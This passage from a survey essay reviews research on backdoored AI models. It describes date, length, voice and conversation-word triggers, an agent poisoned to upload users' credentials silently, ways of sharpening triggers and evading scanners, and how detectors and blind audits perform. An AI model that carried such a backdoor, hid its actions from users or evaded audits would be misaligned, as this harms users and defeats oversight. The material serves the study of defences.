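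Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these methods worked reliably. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

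In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that nearly matched it stopped producing the behaviour. A tester who relied on such prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop them on their own or that anyone has released a model with one.

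A more recent experiment puts the date trigger into an agent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made two otherwise identical versions of about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does software work. One version had a year before 2026 in the system message, where an operator's software often states the date. The other had the year 2026 and an additional command that uploaded the user's credentials.

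In tests on 1,000 new conversations of each kind, the poisoned agents issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on 0% to 0.6% of earlier ones. At the standard setting, none of their replies to the user mentioned the upload. An unpoisoned model shown the same command and its result mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The poisoned agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data came from the original conversations, which contained no upload.

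If a backdoor is triggered by the year 2026, tests run in 2025 with the real date would not have found it, and from 1 January 2026 every user would have supplied the trigger. A date trigger is also one of the easiest to look for, since a tester can run the same prompts with a few dozen different years. That wouldn't work if the trigger is an event. Price and colleagues (2024) tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training data ended, which a tester can't write in advance.

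### Input length

A backdoor can also respond to the length of a text rather than its content. A transformer's positional encoding supplies information about each token's position so that the model can take token order into account. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input's token count reaches a threshold, falls within a range, or equals a specific value. They first tested this on sorting news articles into four topics. Under each condition, four open language models chose the attacker's topic for about 97% to 100% of triggered articles, compared with about 25% for a clean model.

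One experiment tested what the models were responding to by changing only the position information in short articles. Doubling the distances between tokens raised the rate of the attacker's topic from 24.2%, about chance, to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Shifting all positions by the same amount or adding blank tokens that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor therefore depends on how far apart the tokens appear to be.

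A backdoor is more worrying when it can activate without an attacker at the time of use. A chatbot rereads the whole conversation before each answer, so its input grows with every turn. Wen and colleagues trained a model to output a command that emails the conversation to the attacker when the conversation is long, then tested the model with simulated ordinary users.

| Length of conversation | Number of trials | Model issued the email command | Email contained the conversation |
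|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The success criterion in the last column is lenient, because Wen and colleagues checked only the first 30 tokens of each email against the real conversation. The bottom row is based on only 32 trials. They call the result a proof of concept, and a real system would send the emails only if its software carried out such commands without asking.

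Five hundred tokens is about 375 English words. A benchmark of short, separate questions would miss a backdoor that activates beyond that length, but many users would trigger it within a few exchanges just by continuing the conversation. It would activate so often that anyone who read the agent's logs should notice quickly. An attacker who can write the input personally could instead use an exact length, which ordinary conversations would seldom hit.

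Another drawback of length as a trigger is that ordinary training data contains texts of every length with normal answers, which train the model to ignore the condition. When the number of these conflicting examples rose from 20 to 100, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 78% if the trigger was an exact length, but only from 98% to 95% if it was a minimum length.

### A person's voice

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes speech recognisers with a backdoor that a particular person's voice activates. Speech recognisers learn to give the same words the same transcript whoever says them, but some information about the voice remains in their internal activity. The researchers first trained the models to tell speakers apart, then trained them to write "I am hacked" whenever the target spoke and to transcribe other people correctly. For their main target, the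 actor Judi Dench, they used only two minutes of real recordings and another 18 minutes generated with a voice-cloning program, then tested on real recordings from other sessions.

The table shows the share of clips on which the sentence appeared, averaged over three training runs. Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe, while the Qwen models are language models that take audio as input. The last column shows the result for whichever of three standard speech datasets had the most false activations.

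| Model | Target speaker | Other speakers | Worst standard collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The backdoors in the two transcription models are selective. Whisper's 1.7% is about four false activations in 240 clips. The backdoors in the Qwen models are easy to notice, since a tester who ran that collection of clips would see "I am hacked" in about a fifth or a quarter of the transcripts. The figure for the smaller Qwen model also varied greatly between training runs.

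Judi Dench was an easier target than four other actors, for whom the attack succeeded only 50% to 68% of the time on Whisper-medium. Voices similar to the target's could also activate the backdoor. When the target was Naomi Watts, it activated on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and ten of those speakers activated it at least once. False activations were generally rare for randomly chosen people.

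A false sentence in a transcript is easy to spot, so Krčo and colleagues also had the models append a request for a bank transfer. Whisper added the request to 93% of the target's transcripts. When the researchers passed the altered transcripts to agents based on four commercial language models, the agents made the transfer 48% to 82% of the time.

Standard test recordings almost never include the target, so testing on more of them only gives more chances for a false activation. A company worried about its chief executive could test the model on that person's voice, since it would have plenty of recordings. A higher error rate may also be a sign of a backdoor. Whisper's word error rate on one collection rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, though ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some speech. A user who trained Whisper further on clean speech would probably remove the backdoor unknowingly,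 because the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.3% or less in every such test. In the smaller Qwen model, the same training sometimes left most of the backdoor in place.

### Conditions that build up over several turns

Zhang and colleagues put their trigger in the model's own answer. A user first asks a harmless question that leads the model to use a particular ordinary word. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies. Neither of the user's messages contains the word, so filters that look for triggers in what users write can't detect it.

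Once the trigger word had appeared, four language models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests. After an unrelated first exchange, they refused 96% to 100%. In one of the models, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker with the trigger word in 95 of 100 pairs that differed by a single word in the earlier answer.

A safety test that makes each harmful request in a new conversation can't activate this backdoor. Adding an ordinary chat before each request wouldn't activate it either, unless the model happened to use the trigger word. The experiments used only two-turn conversations, with the trigger immediately before the request, so they don't show whether the effect would last through a longer conversation.

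An attacker can also keep a trigger in the conversation even if the user changes the wording. The server that receives data from the leaking agents can put the trigger words into the search results it sends back. The agent then repeats them in its answer, so the backdoor can activate again on the next turn.

### Activation by almost the right input

Most of these false activation rates are low, but they usually come from tests on inputs that are nothing like the trigger. For example, the published rates for the data-leaking agents with two-word triggers don't show how often an agent leaks data when a query contains only one of the words.

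Other experiments tested incomplete triggers directly. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used a three-word phrase to change a model's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative. The whole phrase worked 99.2% of the time, and one of its words alone worked 20.9% of the time, though some of those one-word successes will be ordinary mistakes by the model. In general, the attack succeeded more often when more of the phrase was kept.

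In July 2026, Li and colleagues reported much weaker selectivity. They poisoned two language models with three kinds of trigger, each meant to make the models answer harmful questions. They then cut each trigger into ten fragments, some only two or three letters long, and tested each fragment on 50 questions.

| Model | Trigger | Whole trigger | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Invented word | 70% | 32–66% |
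| Llama 2 | Phrase about a company | 66% | 36–70% |
| Llama 2 | Statement of the year | 66% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5 | Invented word | 50% | 6–48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Phrase about a company | 38% | 22–44% |
| Qwen2.5 | Statement of the year | 58% | 20–60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model is not unique, but the table does not show how often the models answered the same questions without a trigger. The poisoning may have made the models worse at refusing, in which case a fragment would appear to work even if it did nothing. This is a real possibility for Llama 2, which answered at least 30% of the questions with every fragment. The evidence from Qwen2.5 is stronger. The last three letters of the invented word got answers to only three of the 50 questions, which suggests that this model still refused most questions by default, while several longer fragments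 got answers to 36% to 48% of them.

They also searched for entirely different strings that would have the same effect as the trigger. Most were gibberish unrelated to the trigger, yet across five models their average success rate was within three percentage points of the trigger's. This is partly because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the trigger's success rate on its own set of questions. Similar searches can also find jailbreaks for clean models, so without running the same search on clean models, it's hard to tell how many of these strings activate the backdoor and how many get around the refusals in some other way. Some scanners try to detect backdoors by finding such substitutes.

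A backdoor can activate even when no part of the trigger is present. Pallakonda and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to a very high level. Their agents then issued the upload command on 2% to 4% of requests with an earlier date. An agent trained only on the clean conversations never did so in 12,000 attempts.

### Training on near misses

Part of a trigger can activate a backdoor because the poisoned data doesn't determine which part matters. If every poisoned example contains the same three words and no clean example contains any of them, a model can fit the data equally well by responding to one word, to all three, or to odd phrasing in general. The attacker can resolve this ambiguity by adding near misses, which are examples that almost match the trigger but have a normal answer. Zhang and colleagues paired each triggering conversation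 with a version in which the earlier answer lacked the word and the model refused. The two dates in SilentCall serve the same purpose.

The ratio of clean to poisoned training examples also affects how selectively a backdoor activates. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of both across 161 training runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models activated on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely.

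Training on near misses doesn't always prevent inputs other than the exact trigger from activating a backdoor. In one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, the refusal rate was 99% after an unrelated first exchange but only 83% after a question that should have led to the trigger word and didn't. Despite the paired training, those conversations were close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor about one time in six.

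An exact length threshold is especially hard to learn because the model represents neighbouring positions similarly. One backdoor was meant to reveal the operator's hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more, but it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and became fully reliable only at 67. Adding more normal examples just below the threshold made the transition sharper but lowered the highest success rate.

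Near misses mattered even more when Wen and colleagues required both a special token and a minimum length to activate the backdoor. With ordinary training, the token began to activate it even in texts that were too short. After they added many near misses with lengths around the minimum, the token alone had almost no effect.

### Two uncommon words

The WildChat frequencies give an idea of how much this changes a tester's chances. Suppose a backdoor requires both "penguin" and "inflation", and a tester runs 10,000 prompts that resemble WildChat rounds. If the two words occur independently, the share of prompts with both is

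0.000887 × 0.002487 ≈ 0.0000022

or about one in 450,000. The table assumes that the full trigger always works and that the tester would recognise the attacker's output. The 20.9% is borrowed from the three-word phrase above, to show what a poorly sharpened trigger might do.

| Backdoor | Expected activations in 10,000 prompts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| "Penguin" is enough | 8.9 | 99.99% |
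| "Inflation" is enough | 24.9 | nearly 100% |
| Needs both, but either alone works 20.9% of the time | 7.1 | 99.9% |
| Needs both, but either alone works 1% of the time | 0.36 | 30% |
| Needs both, and neither alone ever works | 0.022 | 2.2% |

Requiring a second word gives the attacker little protection if each word alone still activates the backdoor a fifth of the time. The tester would almost certainly see the backdoor, even though the prompts would probably never contain both words. Near-miss training prevents these accidental activations, which are almost the tester's only chance of finding the backdoor.

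The calculation depends heavily on the words being unrelated. If half of the prompts with "penguin" also contained the second word, the full trigger would appear about 4.4 times in 10,000 prompts, and the tester would have a 99% chance of seeing it even with perfect near-miss training. The data-leaking agents use words that naturally occur together, so the intended users are more likely to supply the trigger, but so is a tester who uses realistic questions from the same field.

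## Tests of detectors and audits on poisoned models

Sending ordinary prompts and reading the answers is a slow way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. Detectors look for other signs, such as unusual internal activity, changed weights, or outputs that vary less than they should. Most detectors for image generators are prompt filters, which check each prompt for a trigger while the system is in use. An auditor who has just downloaded a model must instead decide whether the model itself is poisoned, usually with no triggered prompt to try. A filter can score close to 100% in a published test and still be little help to the auditor, because the researchers who ran the test supplied the triggers.

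### Attention maps and repeated pictures

T2IShield is a filter that uses the denoiser's attention maps to detect triggers. A strong trigger dominates the maps of the other words, which makes all the maps more alike. The simpler version, FTT, measures how much the maps differ with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) and flags a prompt if they differ too little. The other version, CDA, compares the covariances of the maps, using a classifier that must be trained beforehand. Both need the model's weights, because a user who sees only the generated images has no access to the attention maps.

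UFID needs only outputs. It makes several variations of a prompt, generates a picture from each, and averages the similarity over all pairs. For n pictures,

density = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ similarity(picture i, picture j), summed over all pairs

If a trigger forces the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt says, the density is high. The cut-off comes from clean prompts.

Jiang and colleagues tested both filters on CBACT2I, their two-part backdoor, and on the encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues. They used 3,000 prompts, of which 60 had a trigger, and reported F1 scores:

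F1 = 2 × triggered prompts caught / (all prompts flagged + all triggered prompts)

| Filter | CBACT2I, fixed picture | CBACT2I, style | Encoder attack, whole scene | Encoder attack, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 97.5% | 14.3% | 97.6% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 93.6% | 13.8% | 95.2% | 13.5% |
| UFID | 87.2% | 16.5% | 88.5% | 17.0% |

The attacker's target explains nearly all of the variation in detection. If the trigger replaces the whole picture, the other words in the prompt no longer affect the output, and both filters detect this. If the trigger only changes the style to Van Gogh's, the objects in the prompt, such as a bear or a toilet, still appear, so the maps and the pictures vary almost as usual. The older attack, which sits entirely in the encoder, was just as easy or hard to detect, so splitting the backdoor between two components made hardly any difference.

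The low scores are hard to interpret because so few prompts had triggers. A filter that flagged everything would score 3.9%, so 14% is an improvement on that. But T2IShield would score 14.3% if it flagged ten prompts and five of them had triggers, and also if it flagged 780 prompts and caught all 60 triggered ones. In the first case it would be nearly useless, because it would miss 55 triggered prompts. In the second it would still be usable, despite 720 false alarms. The high scores are easier to interpret. For example, 97.5% is consistent with catching 59 triggered prompts and raising two false alarms.

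Jiang and colleagues also tried ONION, a perplexity filter that needs no access to the image model. At its most aggressive setting, its removal rate was only 31% for the look-alike letter and 26% for the trigger word. It also removed words the user wanted, and the CLIP score on the look-alike test fell from 26.1 at the mildest setting to 21.5 at the most aggressive.

None of these tests covers the most important claim about a two-part backdoor, that each half can escape detection by itself. Jiang and colleagues infer this from dormancy, but they report detector scores only for the complete poisoned pipeline. UFID would presumably find nothing in a half-poisoned pipeline, since the attacker's picture never appears. T2IShield's result is harder to predict, because a poisoned encoder still marks the embedding and a clean denoiser calculates its attention maps from that embedding. The maps might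 therefore change even if the picture looks normal.

Dormancy does not protect the attacker from a filter in the finished system, though, because by then both halves are in place and the trigger arrives with the prompt.

### Backdoors that change only part of a picture

Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, traced the older filters' failures to the assumption that a trigger dominates the whole picture. They masked one word at a time in triggered prompts and measured how much the model's neuron activity changed. For backdoors that replace the whole picture, masking an ordinary word barely changed this activity. For BadT2I and EvilEdit, which can alter a patch or a single object, masking an ordinary word still changed it. In all four attacks they examined, however, masking the trigger changed the activity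 more than masking another word.

Their filter, NaviT2I, uses this difference. For each word k, apart from very common ones like "the", it calculates

V(k) = change in neuron activity when word k is masked / change in the prompt's embedding

and then divides the largest V by the average of the rest, leaving out the top quarter. A prompt with one unusually influential word gets a high score. The filter needs the weights and a sample of clean prompts, but no example of a trigger.

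NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step for each masked prompt. The words have most influence while the picture is still nearly all noise, and Zhai and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that the difference two prompts can make shrinks roughly as

exp( −1 / (2σ²) )

as the noise level σ falls. Stopping after one step makes the filter fast. It took 1.2 seconds per prompt, against 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

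The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for random guessing. Across eight attacks, NaviT2I averaged 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield and 69.3% for UFID. NaviT2I did worst on EvilEdit, with an AUROC of 85.5% and 71.7% of prompts classified correctly.

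NaviT2I flags a prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, it will wrongly flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. A service could raise the cut-off to reduce these errors, but it would then miss more triggers.

An obvious way around this is to use a trigger with no particular word to mask. Zhai and colleagues tried using a writing style, but it worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated on 16.3% of ordinary ones. They suggested that the denoiser may be bad at learning such triggers. A later attack called IBA succeeded with sentence structure as the trigger by poisoning the text encoder.

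IBA is the hardest case in the tests by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. Their filter, SET, disturbs the model and measures how it responds. In cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that brings in the prompt, a matrix of scores S decides how much each word counts at each point of the picture, and V holds the content taken from the words. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ:

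response(λ) = softmax( λS ) V

A large λ concentrates the attention on a few words and a small λ spreads it out. SET then measures the mean squared difference between response(λ) and the normal response(1). For λ close to 1, this is approximately

difference ≈ Γ × (λ − 1)²

where Γ describes how sensitive a type of prompt is to the disturbance. If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, their responses separate. SET collects these differences over several layers, denoising steps and values of λ, learns from 1,000 clean prompts what range is normal, and flags anything outside it. Like NaviT2I, it needs the weights and clean prompts but no trigger.

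The table compares the filters on the two most subtle attacks. The first column comes from the tests by Zhai and colleagues, and the others come from the tests of SET.

| Filter | EvilEdit, AUROC (Zhai) | EvilEdit, AUROC (SET study) | IBA, AUROC | IBA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, CDA | 57.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| UFID | 42.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% | 50.0% |
| NaviT2I | 85.5% | 70.8% | 54.9% | 52.1% |
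| SET | not tested | 83.4% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

T2IShield's 5.5% on IBA is far below the roughly 50% expected by chance, so it did separate IBA's prompts from clean ones, but in the wrong direction. IBA is designed to reduce the traces that triggers leave inside the model, and it seems to have gone too far, making triggered prompts look more normal than clean ones. A filter that also flagged unusually low scores would have caught most of them. SET avoids this problem because it measures distance from the normal range in any direction.

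In SET's own tests on IBA, it ranked triggered prompts above clean ones 92.9% of the time (the AUROC), but classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly, apparently because the boundary it learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place. Someone with a few triggered prompts could correct the boundary, but a real user wouldn't have any.

The scores also depend heavily on who ran the test. NaviT2I's AUROC on EvilEdit is 15 points lower in the SET study than in the NaviT2I paper. T2IShield's CDA version got at most 70.7% on BadT2I in one study and 99.8% in the other. I would trust the order of the filters within one table more than any single figure. Some filters also can't run on newer generators. T2IShield needs the attention maps of a U-Net, so it can't run on Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviT2I still reached 99.9% on that model for the encoder attack on whole scenes and 82.8% for styles.

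### A filter that sees only pictures

The newer filters described so far need the model's weights, which customers of an online service don't have. *BlackMirror* needs only prompts and pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and *BlackMirror* keeps those that appear in at least half of these lists. Objects found only in the prompt or only in the picture are suspicious. If the prompt asks for a dog on a sofa and the picture shows a cat on a sofa, both the dog and the cat are suspicious.

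Image generators make such mistakes without any backdoor, so the filter then checks whether the mistake persists. It removes some of the matching objects from the prompt (here, the sofa), generates five new pictures, and asks the vision-language model about each suspicious object. If p(i) is the model's probability that a new object appears in picture i,

stability = (1/5) × Σ p(i)

For a missing object, 1 − p(i) replaces p(i). The filter flags the prompt if any object's stability is above 0.999. Similar checks cover added patches and styles, so the user has to know the general kinds of backdoor to expect.

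This second stage cut the share of clean prompts that raised an alarm from 93% to 15%. BlackMirror's average F1 over eight attacks was 89.5%, compared with 72.3% for UFID. It also did better than NaviT2I on EvilEdit (85.7% against 68.9%), even though NaviT2I had access to the weights. False alarm rates on object-replacement attacks are below 5% according to the paper's text, but the results table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.34% for EvilEdit. The samples also look small, since three false alarms in 29 prompts would give the EvilEdit rate.

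BlackMirror's 89.5% is not comparable with the 14% to 17% that older filters scored on CBACT2I's style backdoor, because F1 falls steeply as triggers become rarer. Half of BlackMirror's test prompts had a trigger, compared with 2% in the CBACT2I test. On its two style attacks, BlackMirror caught 96% and 100% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on 20% to 28% of clean ones. At those rates, a set of 3,000 prompts with 60 triggers would produce about 60 catches and 590 to 820 false alarms, for an F1 of 12% to 17%. A stricter cut-off would help, but it would miss more triggered prompts. On this evidence, BlackMirror may be no better at finding a rare style trigger than the filters it is meant to replace.

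### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* describes a scanner, released in February 2026, that examines a model before anyone uses it. Neural Cleanse, an older tool, reconstructs triggers from image classifiers, but it failed to flag any BadBone model. Microsoft's scanner relies instead on the tendency of language models to memorise training data.

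TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes a scanner that first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, some of which may come from the poisoned examples. The scanner then picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one as a possible trigger, and ranks them. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't need a triggered prompt, a clean copy of the model, or any knowledge of what the backdoor does. The procedure also requires no training, which makes it practical to scan many models.

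The Hacker News (2026) lists three signals behind the method. One is the leaked training text itself. Another appears when a candidate is put into a prompt. Each token in a language model can only attend to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of the attention has the shape of a triangle. A real trigger produces a "double triangle", because the model attends to the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy,

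H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each possible next token. If a trigger always leads to the same sentence, H drops almost to zero whatever the user asked. A backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into every program should give a weaker signal, since its output still depends on the request.

The remaining signal is that partial or approximate triggers often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Li and colleagues' tests of trigger fragments on language models are consistent with this. They also found that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so a scanner can try a candidate in one position and expect a fair result. An attacker who trains the model not to respond to near misses would make scanning somewhat harder.

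This approach depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples and reproducing them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a model of their own. The model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but behaves normally when a user merely mentions the books. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

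This is weaker evidence against Microsoft's scanner than it sounds, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested only plain sampling, not the full scanner. Their trigger is also an attitude that users can express in countless ways, and a fixed phrase repeated in hundreds of poisoned examples should be easier to memorise. They got one hit in 512 samples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. At the upper end, a few thousand samples would yield dozens of hits. But a clean model presumably also mentions Harry Potter now and then, so the single hit may have nothing to do with the poisoning.

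### Comparing a model with an imitation of itself

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which needs the suspect model's weights, a related model known to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on those prompts. If h(l, x) is the suspect's activity in layer l for prompt x and r(l, x) the imitation's, the training minimises

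average over x of Σ ‖ r(l, x) − h(l, x) ‖², summed over layers

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns how the suspect normally works and doesn't learn the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for disagreement:

score(x) = Σ ( 1 − cos( r(l, x), h(l, x) ) ), summed over layers

The disagreement extends beyond the trigger to prompts on related subjects, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had no information about the backdoors. For the Voldemort model, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of them activates the backdoor. A group about obsessions with other fictional worlds also scored high.

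One of the models has a two-condition backdoor and takes a political slant only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average without the other condition. An auditor reading the list could have noticed both conditions and then tested them together.

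The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.17 to 0.31. It has trouble with triggers that are arbitrary strings, such as passwords, because no ordinary subject is close to them. For two models with such triggers, the top of the list was full of requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had tampered with the refusals, but any two separately trained models handle such requests somewhat differently.

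A few groups close to the triggers were in the pool because the researchers asked for them. They thought any large collection would probably include such subjects, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for some of the others. A more serious problem is that Haselhorst and colleagues give no false alarm rate for clean models. About 26 of the 518 groups will always rank in the top 5%, even in a clean model, so an auditor can't tell from the ranking alone whether a model has a backdoor.

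The choice of clean model also matters. When a Llama model imitated a poisoned Qwen, the ranking scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 (chance is 0.28), and almost nothing in the top ten was relevant.

An attacker who knows the method can train the poisoned model to resemble a clean one internally. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude from tests on the Voldemort model that this doesn't work without sacrificing the backdoor. Their numbers seem less reassuring to me. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. Many attackers would accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

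### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a cheaper way to read internal activity. It multiplies the activity h in one layer by a fixed list of numbers w and adds up the results:

score = w · h

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) builds a probe from pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as an assistant answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The method needs no examples of the trigger. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, the probe distinguished prompts that activated the backdoor from others with an AUROC above 99%. Because its score rises only on triggered prompts, the probe could filter prompts in a running system but would miss the backdoor in an audit that never hit the trigger.

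Other backdoors may not leave the same trace. When Li and colleagues added triggers to harmful requests, the models' internal activity came to resemble their activity on harmless ones. A probe meant to detect signs of danger could therefore be less likely to flag a harmful request when the trigger is present. Nobody seems to have run the sleeper-agent probe on those models, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

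Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture. They rewrite a model's activity x as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time:

x ≈ b + h1 d1 + h2 d2 + … + hn dn

Each d is a direction in the activity, each h is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on language models with the Latin-phrase backdoor for French and a similar one for German. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. To test whether these features had any control over the backdoor, they removed them from triggered prompts and added them to clean ones.

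The table shows two autoencoders for the French backdoor, from the same layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

| Where the features are | F1 for detecting the trigger | French output when a feature is added to clean prompts | Effect of removing the features from triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
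| Attention | 1.00 | 1% | no reduction in French |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | French falls from 82% to 3% |

The attention output and the residual stream both contain an almost perfect trigger detector, but only the features in the residual stream control what the model does. A defender who found and deleted the attention feature would have left the backdoor working. For the German backdoor, removing features from the residual stream cut German output from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. The models had seen much less German than French in training, which may be why a single feature wasn't enough to activate the backdoor.

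This is good evidence that detection and repair are separate problems, at least in these models. Antoun and colleagues also tried a model with 24 billion parameters, but the autoencoders didn't train reliably. Backdoors that release behaviour a model was trained to suppress could be controlled from somewhere else.

### Comparing weights with the original

An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights to see what changed. In Microsoft's Lazarus work, from November 2026, behavioural tests missed changes to fewer than ten neurons, but a comparison with the original weights revealed them. If the rest of the model is identical, nearly all the differences are zero and the altered neurons stand out, however rare the trigger is. Critics point out that Microsoft published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

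The false alarm rate is the more important omission. People usually download a modified model because they want the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and an adapter consists entirely of changes. An auditor who compares the weights with the original's then learns only that somebody trained the model, which was already known, and can't tell whether a small part of the training served another purpose. The comparison is much better suited to a model that is supposed to be an exact copy, or to one whose publisher says which parts have changed.

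A comparison also needs a clean original, as does the imitation method. If the poison got in during pretraining, as in the experiments with 250 documents, the original has the backdoor too, and comparing the two models doesn't reveal it.

### Audits by people who don't know what to look for

Researchers who test their own detector on their own backdoor know the answer in advance, an advantage that blind audits remove. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had the weights and the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches through the data and unusual prompts. The team that failed could only prompt the model and read its answers.

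The audit involved only one model and four teams, too few to give a success rate that applies elsewhere. The hidden objective also influenced many ordinary answers, so the teams could see signs of it from the start. A backdoor with a rare trigger would have given them much less evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of audit as feasible but labour-intensive.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested detectors on a larger scale. Its organisers ran participating teams' detection programs on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen. But unlike someone auditing a stranger's model, the teams also received labelled example models to develop their programs on, so they had a good idea of what kinds of backdoor to expect.

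Antoun and colleagues approximated a blind audit by removing every trigger from the autoencoder's training text. Some features still detected the triggers well, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and adding certain features to clean prompts switched the language more than 90% of the time. However, these features could be ones for writing French or German, which any bilingual model would have. The researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine. An auditor without triggered prompts would have tens of thousands of features to search and no obvious way to tell which to examine first.

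## Proofs and calculations about what testing can find

An auditor without a special detector can still run prompts through a model and read the answers. The chance that this reveals a backdoor depends on the share p of test prompts that contain the trigger, the probability a that the backdoor activates when the trigger is present, and the probability r that the tester recognises the result. A single prompt reveals the backdoor with probability p × a × r, or par for short. For n independent prompts, the formula for repeated attempts then gives

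chance of finding the backdoor = 1 − (1 − par)^n

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used to check the colluding adapters, has 14,042 test questions. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor then always activates, and the tester always notices. A test of that size would find the backdoor with probability 1 − 0.999999^14,042, or about 1.4%.

To be 95% sure of finding it, the tester needs (1 − par)^n to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − par). The top is almost exactly −3, and for small values the bottom is close to −par, so

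prompts needed ≈ 3 / par

For the one-in-a-million trigger, that is 3 million prompts, or 213 tests the size of MMLU. Conversely, if n prompts turn up nothing, the tester can rule out only backdoors with par above 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 14,042 clean answers, that limit is about one in 4,700. A backdoor just below the limit would activate around 200 times a day in a service that handled a million similar prompts a day.

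Even 1.4% is too high for a real benchmark run, because r is rarely 1. Qwen2.5-7B scores about 73% on MMLU, so it already gets about 3,700 questions wrong, and someone who looks only at the final score will not notice one more. A multiple-choice exam also can't reveal some backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, because the model only chooses between four answers.

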